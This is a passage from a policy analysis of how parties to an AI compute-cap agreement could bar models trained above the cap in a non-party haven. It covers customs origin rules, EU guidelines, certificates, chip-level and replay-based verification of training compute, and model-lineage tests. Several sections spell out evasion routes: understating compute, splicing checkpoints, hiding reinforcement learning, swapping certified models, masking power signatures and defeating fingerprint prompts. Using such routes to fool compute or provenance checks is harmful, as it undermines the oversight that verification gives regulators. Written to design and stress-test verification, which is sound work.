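| Change of tariff heading | Haven | The party state, if the firm builds the model into a device |
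| Share of value added | Party state, if Model H was free | The haven, if officials count the cost of training |
| Listed operation | Haven, if the list names the main training run | The party state, if the list names fine-tuning |

For a cap to work, the model's origin must be the haven, where the developer used more than 99.99 percent of the compute. The new-name test is the easiest to manipulate, since the developer can easily rename the model and the model does have a new use. *Rules of Origin, Trade, and Customs* describes a substantial transformation as one that gives a product its "essential character". Under that definition, the case for the haven is stronger, because the medical model got its language and reasoning abilities from the main training run. But a court could easily decide the other way about a product that only hospitals buy.

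Tariff headings barely fit models, because a file sent over the internet has no heading. On a portable drive, both Model H and the medical version fall under heading 8523, which covers recorded media, so the heading doesn't change and the model still originates in the haven. If the firm installed the model in a hospital scanner, however, the scanner would have a different heading and could count as the party state's product.

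The result of the value test depends on how officials measure value. If they count what the firm in the party state paid for foreign materials, and Model H's weights are free, the firm appears to have added all of the value. If they compare costs instead, most of the value comes from the haven, where the training run cost $84 million. Fine-tuning needs only about 830 chip-hours, or less than $2,000 of computing at $2 an hour. Even if the firm spent $5 million on doctors and data, the haven would account for 94 percent of the total. WTO rules require governments to state how they calculate such percentages but do not prescribe a method.

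Ignoring small amounts of foreign content would be a serious mistake. If a voice assistant that runs on Model H costs a carmaker $30, it accounts for only 0.1 percent of the price of a $30,000 car. A 10 percent allowance would therefore admit Model H inside the car even though the parties had banned it as a separate product.

The listed-operation test is the only one that reliably assigns a model's origin to the place where it was trained, as a cap requires, provided that lawmakers name the main training run as the operation. They should not offer it as one option among several. When a product has alternative rules, the Malaysian annex lets the exporter choose which one to satisfy. With that choice, a seller would pick whichever test gave its model an origin outside the haven.

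The customs tests tend not to identify the haven as a model's origin because they assign origin by the last important step in production, whereas a compute cap applies to an earlier step. For example, baking turns eggs into a new product, so a cake originates in the bakery's country even if its eggs came from caged hens in another country.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

The nearest existing rule for models is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission decided that a firm that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as the indicator of such a change.

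The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, make the threshold relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present. A firm whose modification does meet it need only document its own changes. However, if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too.

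This rule decides who must test and document a model, not which country the model comes from. A firm that crossed the threshold would become a provider whether it was in Paris or in the haven. The rule also treats the original developer differently from other firms, because the Commission regards a model as the same model however much its original developer retrains it. Responsibility can also move without any retraining. If a developer clearly forbids use of its model in the Union, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells that product there becomes the provider instead.

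Legislators looking for an origin rule might still borrow the one-third threshold, since it offers a number where customs law offers arguments about character. Suppose the parties decided that a model becomes a product of the party state once a firm there has used more than a third of the original compute to modify it. To give Model H a new origin, the firm would need more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice what the cap allows. For smaller haven-trained models, the rule would fail:

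| Compute used in the haven | Needed in a party state (just over) | Lawful under the 10^25 cap? | Total in the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | Yes | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2.9 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Yes | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 6 × 10^25 (Model H) | 2 × 10^25 | No | 8 × 10^25 |

In the first case, a firm with 10,000 H100s could do the required training in about two weeks for roughly $7 million, and then sell a model with twice the permitted compute as a domestic product. If the threshold is a fraction f of the original compute, a firm can lawfully "naturalise" any model trained with less than the cap divided by f. A threshold of one third therefore admits models up to three times the cap, and raising it to a half would still admit models up to twice the cap. Only a threshold equal to the original compute would close the loophole, because a haven-trained model above the cap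 could then meet it only through a second run that also exceeded the cap.

The Commission's fallback for missing information would make an origin rule even easier to evade. If a modifier cannot learn or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The developer of Model H could therefore hide how much compute it had used and cut the amount needed to change the model's origin by a factor of six, to well below the cap. If officials believed that Model H was an ordinary model, the threshold would be a third of 10^23 FLOP, which takes 10,000 H100s a little over two hours. These low thresholds make sense for allocating duties because they make more firms responsible, but in an origin rule they would release more models from the ban.

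An annex to the same guidelines contains a better solution. To determine whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission counts the compute behind any existing weights that the developer built on. Under that method, the "naturalised" model in the first row has used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and breaks the cap, and the medical version of Model H inherits all 6 × 10^25. The method also deals with a developer that divides one long run among seven countries, using less than 10^25 FLOP in each. (It does not count the compute behind a parent model used for distillation.)

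If the parties counted compute cumulatively, they would hardly need to assign a nationality to a model. They would need to know its total compute and whether that total included a run that broke the cap. The drawback is that even a lightly modified version of Model H would always be above the cap. A hospital that adapted a downloaded copy might break the law on training as well as the law on imports, unless the parties wrote separate rules for the two.

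### Making the importer prove its case

Either approach requires facts about training that the developer may hide. The United States faced a similar problem with Xinjiang, a region of western China where it says the authorities subject Uyghurs and other minorities to forced labour. American officials cannot freely inspect factories there, so a law in force since June 2022 puts the burden of proof on importers. According to a US government *Fact Sheet* (2024), customs officers refuse goods produced wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a published list, unless the importer proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that they were not made with forced labour.

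The ban covers goods produced even partly in Xinjiang, so it also applies to goods made elsewhere from Xinjiang materials. A shirt sewn in Vietnam from Xinjiang cotton is Vietnamese for tariff purposes, but it is still banned.

*New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) explains the customs guidance of June 2026. If officers suspect an importer's goods, the importer has 30 days to respond. It can argue that its supply chain has no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, or accept the link and try to prove that nobody used forced labour. If officers have already established the link, they exclude the goods, and the importer has 180 days to protest. Sworn statements and incomplete records are unlikely to satisfy officers. If an importer accepts the link, a gap in one supplier's records can defeat its whole claim. Officers may also use isotopic tests, which compare chemical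 traces in a material with those of the place it supposedly came from.

The list reached 190 entities in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports that customs officers have refused entry to more than 24,300 shipments worth nearly $1 billion. That is about a quarter of the value of all detained shipments, which Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) puts at nearly $4 billion. According to an earlier count by Parks, of an American association of exporters and importers, officers had detained 16,755 shipments, refused 10,274 and released 5,783 by July 2025. The reported number of refusals has more than doubled since then, but the real increase is probably smaller, because the 2026 statistics count each import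 transaction separately, as GHY's *CBP Revamps Forced Labor Website and Updates UFLPA Dashboard* explains.

Enforcement has been uneven. Troutman's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) reports a peak of about 7,325 stopped shipments in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, but most of them must have been stopped early in the year. CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* found that officers stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025. McAllister and colleagues consider enforcement in fiscal 2026 broadly similar to the year before, while Covington sees a marked fall since January 2025. The value of stopped shipments supports Covington's view. Parks gives a total of $3.69 billion by July 2025, and Troutman gives $3.81 billion by early 2026. If the two totals are comparable, officers stopped about $120 million of goods in roughly six months, an amount they had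 previously stopped about every five weeks. Reversing the burden of proof spares officials from investigating foreign factories, but they still have to stop the goods.

A similar presumption for AI would treat every model from a haven, and every model derived from such a model, as having exceeded the cap unless the seller proved otherwise. Hiding the compute used to train Model H would then hurt its developer's case, whereas under the Commission's fallback it would help. In a letter published by the Office of Chris Smith (2026), Republican and Democratic members of Congress argue that the lack of trustworthy audits in China is a reason to keep the existing presumption. Parties to an AI agreement would have the same reason to apply a presumption to a haven that refused inspectors.

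The presumption would be less harsh than a ban on everything from an uncertified country, because the haven's smaller developers could still qualify. But the developer of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would have to show that it had recorded all of the training and had not started from somebody else's weights. Proving that there were no further training runs is much harder than producing an invoice for cotton, and whether any technical evidence could prove it is a separate question. The American rule also depends on an importer whose goods can be held at a port. When customers use Model H on servers in the haven, there is no shipment to hold, so the parties would have to place the burden of proof on a local cloud company, reseller or business customer.

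Another American law presumes that goods made by North Korean citizens anywhere in the world involve forced labour, as McAllister and colleagues describe. The parties could similarly target developers by presuming that every model from a firm known to have exceeded the cap is in violation, wherever the firm trained it. This would also put the firm's smaller, lawful models at risk.

### Certificates that travel with the product

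The diamond trade uses certificates to deal with a similar problem. Governments launched the Kimberley Process in 2003 to stop rebel armies from financing wars with diamonds. Each international shipment of rough diamonds must travel in a tamper-resistant container with a certificate from the exporting government, and members may not trade rough diamonds with non-members. The Kimberley Process certifies each shipment, whereas Trager and colleagues would certify a country's regulation of AI.

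A certificate for a model could name its developer, the place of training and the FLOP used, and include a digital fingerprint of the weights. Parties would accept certificates only from one another, so Model H could not get a valid one. However, fine-tuning would create a gap, because it changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. The Kimberley Process has the same gap, since it covers only rough diamonds and lets cut and polished ones cross borders without a certificate. To close this gap for models, the parties would have to require every firm that modifies a model to get a new certificate that cites the old one and adds the new compute.

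Certificates are also only as reliable as the governments that issue them. Global Witness, a campaign group that helped expose the trade in conflict diamonds, left the Kimberley Process in 2011 because it thought members were tolerating abuses. A government that wanted to help its own AI companies might likewise certify a false FLOP count.

### Goods made with a banned input

The Montreal Protocol required its parties to decide whether they could restrict imports from non-parties of goods made with the controlled chemicals but not containing them. Electronics factories, for example, used one of these chemicals, CFC-113, to clean circuit boards, and it evaporated before the finished radio was sold. In November 1993 (InforMEA, *Decision V/17*, 1993), the parties decided that such restrictions were "not feasible" at that stage. They gave no reasons in the text of the decision (UNEP, *Decision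 V/17*), but they asked the treaty's technical panel to return to the question at regular intervals. A pump designed with Model H raises the same difficulty as the radio. The Xinjiang law does cover goods in which a banned input is no longer obvious, but cotton leaves fibres in the shirt and invoices with each supplier, while an engineer's conversation with Model H may leave no record outside the haven.

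## Can the place and size of a training run be proved?

A certificate for a model would have to establish who carried out its main training run, where, and with how much compute. Each fact needs its own evidence. A lease may show who controlled a set of chips but not what the chips did, and a log of the computation may show the run's size without naming the company that ordered it. Of the three facts, size matters most for a compute cap and is the hardest to prove.

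### Developers' own figures

Developers often describe a new model in a model card, a short document on how they built it and what it can do. Some cards state the training compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the European Union, the United States under its withdrawn executive order, and the United Kingdom have relied on compute figures from developers, and none has set up an independent technical check. Such a declaration requires only the developer's cooperation. It proves little by itself, but regulators can check whether its parts are consistent.

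Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, compare two ways to calculate compute. One is the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The other multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run in seconds and the share of peak speed achieved. For Model H, this gives

10^4 × 10^15 × (1.5 × 10^7) × 0.4 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

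The two results usually agree to within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of false reporting, but a developer could substantially understate its compute without reaching that threshold. If Model H's developer gave the true number of chips and days but claimed to have used 7.5 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion, the first method would give 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the cap. The two results would differ by a factor of 6.7, which is suspicious but below the threshold. A developer could also falsify both sets of figures so that they matched, and Erben and colleagues accept that comparing them cannot detect this.

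### Records from cloud and power companies

A cloud company's billing records are better evidence, because the company has less reason to lie. They show who rented which chips, where, and for how long. They give only an upper limit on training compute, since the customer may have left chips idle or used them for other work. Software can help distinguish training from other uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, although nobody had systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise their work.

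Cloud records are available now, but a developer can split its work among several cloud companies or use its own data centre. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove compliance. Electricity bills could provide a further check. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. At that rate, Model H's run would have used about 42 gigawatt-hours, compared with about 6 for a lawful run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the same chips.

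The computer platform that runs a training job could also sign a record of it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that lists the data, settings and resulting model in a signed "bill of materials". Anyone can then check whether the files have changed. So far the prototype handles only small tasks, such as classifying images, and its record is only as trustworthy as the platform's operator.

### Signed records from the chips

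*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that the chips themselves keep records. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip's work and compute a hash of the part of the model in its memory. A hash is a short code that changes completely if the data change, so it identifies the weights without revealing them. An inspector who later examined the chip would ask its owner to account for the training run that produced those weights. Having no such account, or one that showed a run above the cap, would count against the owner.

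Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days, so by the end of Model H's run nearly every chip involved would hold several snapshots taken after the run passed the cap. If the developer had mixed those 10,000 chips with 990,000 others, a random sample of 230 would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock equivalent to 30 million H100s. The real stock is about two-thirds of that, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, but it is growing quickly.

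Chips could also help prove where they are by answering signed messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Its operator can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A haven could then have a machine in a party state answer on behalf of a chip at home.

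Some of the necessary hardware exists. An H100 has a built-in key and can sign statements about the software it is running. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of April 2026, this capability did not extend to work shared among many chips, which includes any frontier training run. The paper cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

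Rival governments would also have to trust the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) recommends that states design the security parts together, oversee the factories and take random chips apart. If testers examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000. They would almost certainly pick one from a compromised batch of 10,000, the number used for Model H, but they would still have to find the flaw. As with Gomes's proposal for built-in controls, older chips would not be covered.

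### Repeating parts of the run

A hash identifies a set of weights, but a verifier must still check that the declared training would have produced them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a method for this. The developer gives the verifier its data, its code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the developer's. Small differences are normal, because no two runs on this hardware give exactly the same weights.

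Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier repeats only a few segments. If 5 percent of the segments are false, 60 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But a developer can leave out much of the training while making only one segment false. Model H's developer could start a second run of the same design, save its early checkpoints, and attach them to the last part of Model H's real run. The record would then leave out most of the training. If it had 1,000 segments, only the one containing the join would be false, and 60 random checks would have a 6 percent chance of finding it.

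Choi and colleagues therefore add tests that need little enough computation to run on every segment. A join shows up as an unusually large change in the weights. If the developer hides the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, the verifier can test the checkpoints on recent training data. A model does slightly better for a while on text it has just been trained on, and invented checkpoints do not show this effect in the right places. The method also derives the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so a developer cannot choose a convenient starting point.

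These extra tests use about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training. For a lawful model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, they take about three and a half days on 1,000 H100s, plus the time for any segments the verifier repeats.

However, the main experiments used a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Training Model H took about nine million times as much compute. The memory effect did grow stronger in larger models, up to one billion parameters, the largest size Choi and colleagues tested. They do not claim that their method is secure against every attack, and it would not detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

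The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data do not exist in advance. This gap has become more serious as developers do more training to make models reason, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that the training compute used for reasoning was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

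Two protocols make the developer commit to its record before it knows which parts a verifier will repeat. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a hash covering all the checkpoints from each pass through the data, and the verifier then draws segments at random. *OVIG* (2026) is meant for customers who hire another firm to train a model. A committee repeats random parts of the work, and the firm gets paid only if all of them pass. The customer specifies the starting model, so under a compute cap it could hide earlier training in that model. Verifiers would have to confirm that the starting weights were random, or count the compute used to produce them.

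All these methods need a place where the work can be repeated without either side stealing the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart say a data centre that rival states both trust is a "tall order", and they expect most verification methods to need years of research. But they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now if a government let them in.

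### Why lawful training is easier to prove

A party can order its own developers to keep checkpoints and admit inspectors. Those developers could use cloud records to show who trained a model and where, and rerun segments of the training to show how much compute it took. If the record runs from random starting weights to the weights on sale, the verifier hardly needs to know what else the developer has trained. The main exception is distillation, since the training data might consist of Model H's answers. Erben and colleagues think it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains AI-generated text, let alone which model wrote it.

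To prove that Model H broke the cap, a party would need the same records from a haven that has no duty to supply them. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. That is reasonable for a developer who has accepted the rules, but a developer in a haven might refuse because it is protecting trade secrets or because its government forbids disclosure. It might otherwise disclose the size of the run freely, since the run was legal there, but a market ban would give it a reason not to.

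*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking the work an operator declares from making sure it has declared everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would record a hash of all data entering or leaving a known data centre. An auditor could later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. With 3,200 demands, the auditor would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand. Nobody has built the device yet, and a haven could refuse to install it.

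This imbalance is a reason for a rule that admits only models with verified papers. The seller would have the burden of proof, as with goods from Xinjiang, and officials could refuse Model H without knowing how many FLOP it had used. But the rule would also exclude lawful models whose developers lacked proof.

### Forged papers and missing papers

A seller can misuse a genuine certificate. Model H's developer, for example, could certify a smaller model and then offer hosted access to Model H under the smaller model's name. Repeating the training would not reveal the switch, because the documents would accurately describe the smaller model and customers would never see the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest using secure hardware to confirm that the weights in use are the ones that were examined. Until that works for large models, the parties could certify hosted models only if they run in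 data centres that the parties' inspectors can enter.

Honest developers in poor non-party states may lack the money for audits or live in a country with no recognised verifier. Some could train on rented chips in a party state and use the cloud company's records as evidence. The parties could often admit small open-weight models without a certificate, because the number of parameters limits how much compute a developer is likely to have used. Even with 100 trillion tokens, twice as many as for Model H, a model would need about 17 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP. The parties could exempt models smaller than this unless there were signs that the developer had cut them down or distilled them from a larger one.

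Old models would need an exception too. Their developers may have kept some checkpoints, but they cannot go back and commit to a data order or install recording software on the chips. The parties could list the hashes of weights that were public before the rule took effect and let those models stay on the market. A developer could not backdate Model H onto the list, because its weights would not match any hash. Modified versions of listed models would need their own certificates.

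### When a model seems too good for its stated compute

Officials can sometimes find reason in the model itself to doubt its documents. If Model H's weights are public, anyone can count its parameters, but not the tokens used in training. If it has 200 billion active parameters, the developer could claim that it was trained on 8 trillion tokens, for a lawful total of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model performed much better than others of that size, officials would suspect the claim was false.

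Erben and colleagues explain how officials could turn that suspicion into an estimate. A model's errors in predicting new text fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises, so an analyst can estimate the compute from test results. But as developers find better methods, they need less compute to get the same results. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a rival could match Model H after two years with 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within the cap.

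Uncertainty about the rate of progress makes the estimate worse over time. Suppose an analyst knows only that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to five each year. A model that matched Model H one year later would have needed between 1.2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and that whole range is above the cap. After two years, the range would be 2.4 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the analyst could no longer tell whether the model was lawful.

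Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. If better methods caused part of this, an analyst who relied on older trends would overestimate the compute behind newer models and accuse honest developers. The improvement from a given amount of compute also depends on the type of training. For o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used for the initial training of GPT-4o, yet it improved the model far more per FLOP. Unexpectedly high ability is therefore a good reason to audit a developer, but it is poor evidence that the developer broke the cap.

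### What outsiders can see

A party can gather some evidence without the haven's permission, mostly about buildings and chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how a data centre becomes harder to recognise as it gets smaller:

| H100s on site | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size |
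| 1,000 | 290 days | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 8 years | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling |

In one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones in the sample. An owner may also disguise a site, and no image can show which model was trained there.

Chip sales can show which companies have enough hardware. The research group Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners. But a small diversion can go unnoticed in large totals. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. An error of 1 percent in that figure would be 20,000 H100s, twice what Model H needed.

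Power readings show more about what the chips are doing, but someone has to install a meter. During training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a detector on simulated readings from a whole data centre. The detector caught at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

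An operator could disguise the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The best such strategy hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but the detector still caught at least 87 percent of these runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also increased the compute needed to get the same result by 93 to 267 percent. With that increase, Model H's 174-day run would take 11 to 21 months.

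In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, using real measurements from a single Nvidia H200 chip. However, their probe sat right beside the chip and took ten million readings a second. Both methods suit party states and other places that admit inspectors, but a haven that wanted to protect its developers would not allow the meters.

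Whistleblowers are the only outside source likely to connect a particular model with a company, a place and an amount of compute. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say they may not work, because success depends largely on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The EU AI Act extends the Union's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. An engineer in a haven would have no such protection from the local government, and might see nothing wrong with a training run that was legal there.

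### A trial of the certificates

Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and for tests in which experts try to defeat the verification methods. A useful trial would pay one team to forge certificates for models that had secretly exceeded a small cap set for the trial, while other teams trained models honestly and submitted genuine certificates. Verifiers from rival states would judge each case separately, without knowing which teams were cheating. The forgers should be free to join two runs, hide reinforcement learning, and switch models after certification.

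To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one forgery in twenty would succeed, the organisers would need to see the verifiers catch 59 forgeries in a row. They would also need a similar number of honest cases, because verifiers who rejected everything would catch every forgery. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^21 FLOP costs about $1,400, so 59 forgeries would cost about $83,000 in computing. At 10^23 FLOP, they would cost about $8.3 million. A run of 10^23 FLOP is still only a hundredth of the parties' cap, so the organisers would also need a few runs close to 10^25 FLOP, at more than $12 million each, to check whether the tests still worked at that size.

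## Can ancestry be traced after fine-tuning and distillation?

A lineage test checks statistically whether one model descends from another. Sellers do not always disclose what their products contain, and some products have turned out to run on Chinese base models. If a firm sold a medical model without papers, officials could use a lineage test to check whether the firm had built it from Model H. A match would not show where either model was trained or with how much compute. Officials would have to establish those facts about Model H separately, and could then use the match to apply the ban to the medical model.

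A match with a lawful model would not show that the suspect model is also lawful. A developer in the haven could download a model that a firm in a party state had trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and continue training it with another 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The test would correctly link the result to its lawful ancestor, but the total training compute would be almost six times the cap.

### What the tests compare

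The most direct method compares weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a modified copy stays close to the original. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites work that reconstructs whole family trees of fine-tuned models from their weights. The tester needs both sets of weights, which are easy to get for open-weight models but unavailable if the seller keeps the suspect model on its own servers.

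Other tests compare internal representations, the numbers a model computes on the way from a question to an answer. In one such test, REEF, the tester gives two models the same text and measures how similar their internal representations are. The tester does not need to compare the models' weights, but must be able to run the suspect model and read its internal representations.

A third group of methods requires no access to the suspect model beyond its answers. A developer can plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret question. Model H's developer would have no reason to do this for officials who wanted to ban it, so the officials would have to rely on natural fingerprints, such as unusual mistakes that a model and its descendants share. Finding these usually requires the source model's weights or the probabilities it assigns to possible next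 words. Anyone could get both if Model H were open-weight. If the developer kept the weights private, officials might have neither, but outsiders could not easily fine-tune the model either.

The fourth kind of test uses the random order in which the source model saw its training data.

### Training order as evidence

Developers normally shuffle their training texts before a run. A model remembers texts from late in the run slightly better than early ones, because later training partly overwrites earlier training. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this difference to test whether one model descends from another.

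The test starts from the hypothesis that the suspect model is independent of the source model's training run. If so, there is no reason to expect the suspect to assign higher probabilities to texts that came late in the source's run than to early ones, because their order was random. The tester measures the probability the suspect assigns to each text in a large sample, then calculates the correlation between those probabilities and the texts' positions in the run. A clear positive correlation is evidence that the suspect is descended from the source.

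The correlation is usually only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With a correlation of 0.01 and 10,000 texts, the result is about one standard error above zero, which chance would produce roughly one time in six. With a million texts, it is ten standard errors above zero, which chance can't plausibly explain. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduced the number of queries about tenfold by using an unrelated model to correct for differences in how predictable the texts are.

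Researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is public. The models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most a one in 100 million chance of showing so strong a correlation with that order. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. One OLMo model still showed the correlation after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, although the test then needed 256 million tokens of queries.

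The test also exposed a mistake in the documentation of a Pythia model that researchers often use. Its developers say they trained it on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but the correlations showed that they almost certainly used the version with duplicates.

Sometimes a tester can see only the suspect's text, such as posts from a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for such cases. Counting phrases that matched the training data took more than a million tokens to give even modest evidence. The other method repeats the last part of the source's training with the data in different orders, then checks whether the original model assigns the suspect's text a higher probability than the retrained versions do. This needed only a few hundred tokens, but in small experimental models it stopped working once the suspect had been fine-tuned on a number of documents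 equal to 1 percent of those in the original run. Repeating the last 2 percent of Model H's training once would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $1.7 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The main advantage of using training order is that the false-positive rate follows from the shuffling rather than from guesses about how similar unrelated models tend to be. The main drawback for a compute cap is that the tester must know the order, and only Model H's developer does. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, but a developer facing a ban would have no reason to. The test would be more useful to lawful developers, because a firm wrongly accused of copying Model H could show that its model carried traces of its own documented training run.

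### Results after fine-tuning, merging and compression

Other tests can work without the source developer's help. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) constructed about 300 unusual prompts for each source model. Each prompt makes the model almost equally likely to output either of two particular words, and the tester records which word is more likely. A descendant tends to match the source model's results more often than an unrelated model does.

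They tested this on five source models and 693 altered versions of them. Using only the models' answers, they recognised 87 to 96 percent of the versions with further training, depending on the source model. For quantised versions, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory, the range was 81 to 98 percent. They wrongly matched at most 1.5 percent of unrelated models.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) identifies related models using 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model usually does not. The 56 models tested included fine-tuned, quantised and distilled models, as well as merged models, which combine the weights of two or more models. With the threshold set to allow false matches for 1 percent of unrelated pairs, the method detected 87.8 percent of related pairs. The rate was 93.5 percent in a second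 experiment that varied the instructions and settings of the deployed models.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Hu and colleagues' test on their own collection, where it detected only 7 percent of related pairs at the same false-positive rate. They attribute the older methods' poor results largely to differences in how people query models. A raw model continues a text, while a chat model receives each question inside a fixed template, and many of the comparisons paired a raw model with a chat model. When they removed this difference, the best older method detected 82 percent of related pairs. Published detection rates may therefore be a poor guide to how a test would perform on products on the market.

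Even a false-positive rate of 1 percent would cause many mistaken accusations if officials tested every model. Suppose 10,000 models go on sale in a year and 100 of them descend from Model H. At the rates in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, officials would catch 88 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the flagged models would not descend from Model H.

False matches become more likely if officials compare each suspect with a long list of banned models. With 50 models on the list and an independent 1 percent chance of a false match with each, a model descended from none of them would have a 39 percent chance of matching at least one. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, found that existing tests produced more false matches as the number of candidates grew. Their alternative tests all the candidates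 together. It checks whether the closest candidate is closer to the suspect than chance would explain. If so, it names that candidate as an ancestor and repeats the check on the rest. On 455 small public models, with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both in 96 percent of cases and named 2.1 candidates on average.

Running a second test on every flagged model would help only if the two tests made different errors, and Wu and colleagues found a reason to expect some overlap. They gave 32 models 250 short prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about a capital city, and compared each model's most likely next words. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the average similarity between models with no known relationship was 0.17. Similarity was 0.33 for models fine-tuned from a common base and 0.35 for models trained separately on identical data. Models from two developers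 who had used much of the same public text could therefore appear to share an ancestor.

Many similarity scores also don't show which model descends from which. A match between Model H and a suspect model may mean that the suspect came from Model H, that Model H came from the suspect, or that both came from an older model. Release dates can often settle this, but not for models that developers kept private.

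### When a seller tries to hide the descent

Most of these results come from models whose makers were not trying to hide anything. Hu and colleagues did test deliberate evasion, and found that someone who knew the exact prompts could defeat the test completely, but someone who knew only the general method rarely escaped detection. Zhang and colleagues did not test their method against deliberate evasion, and warn against using it as the sole basis for enforcement.

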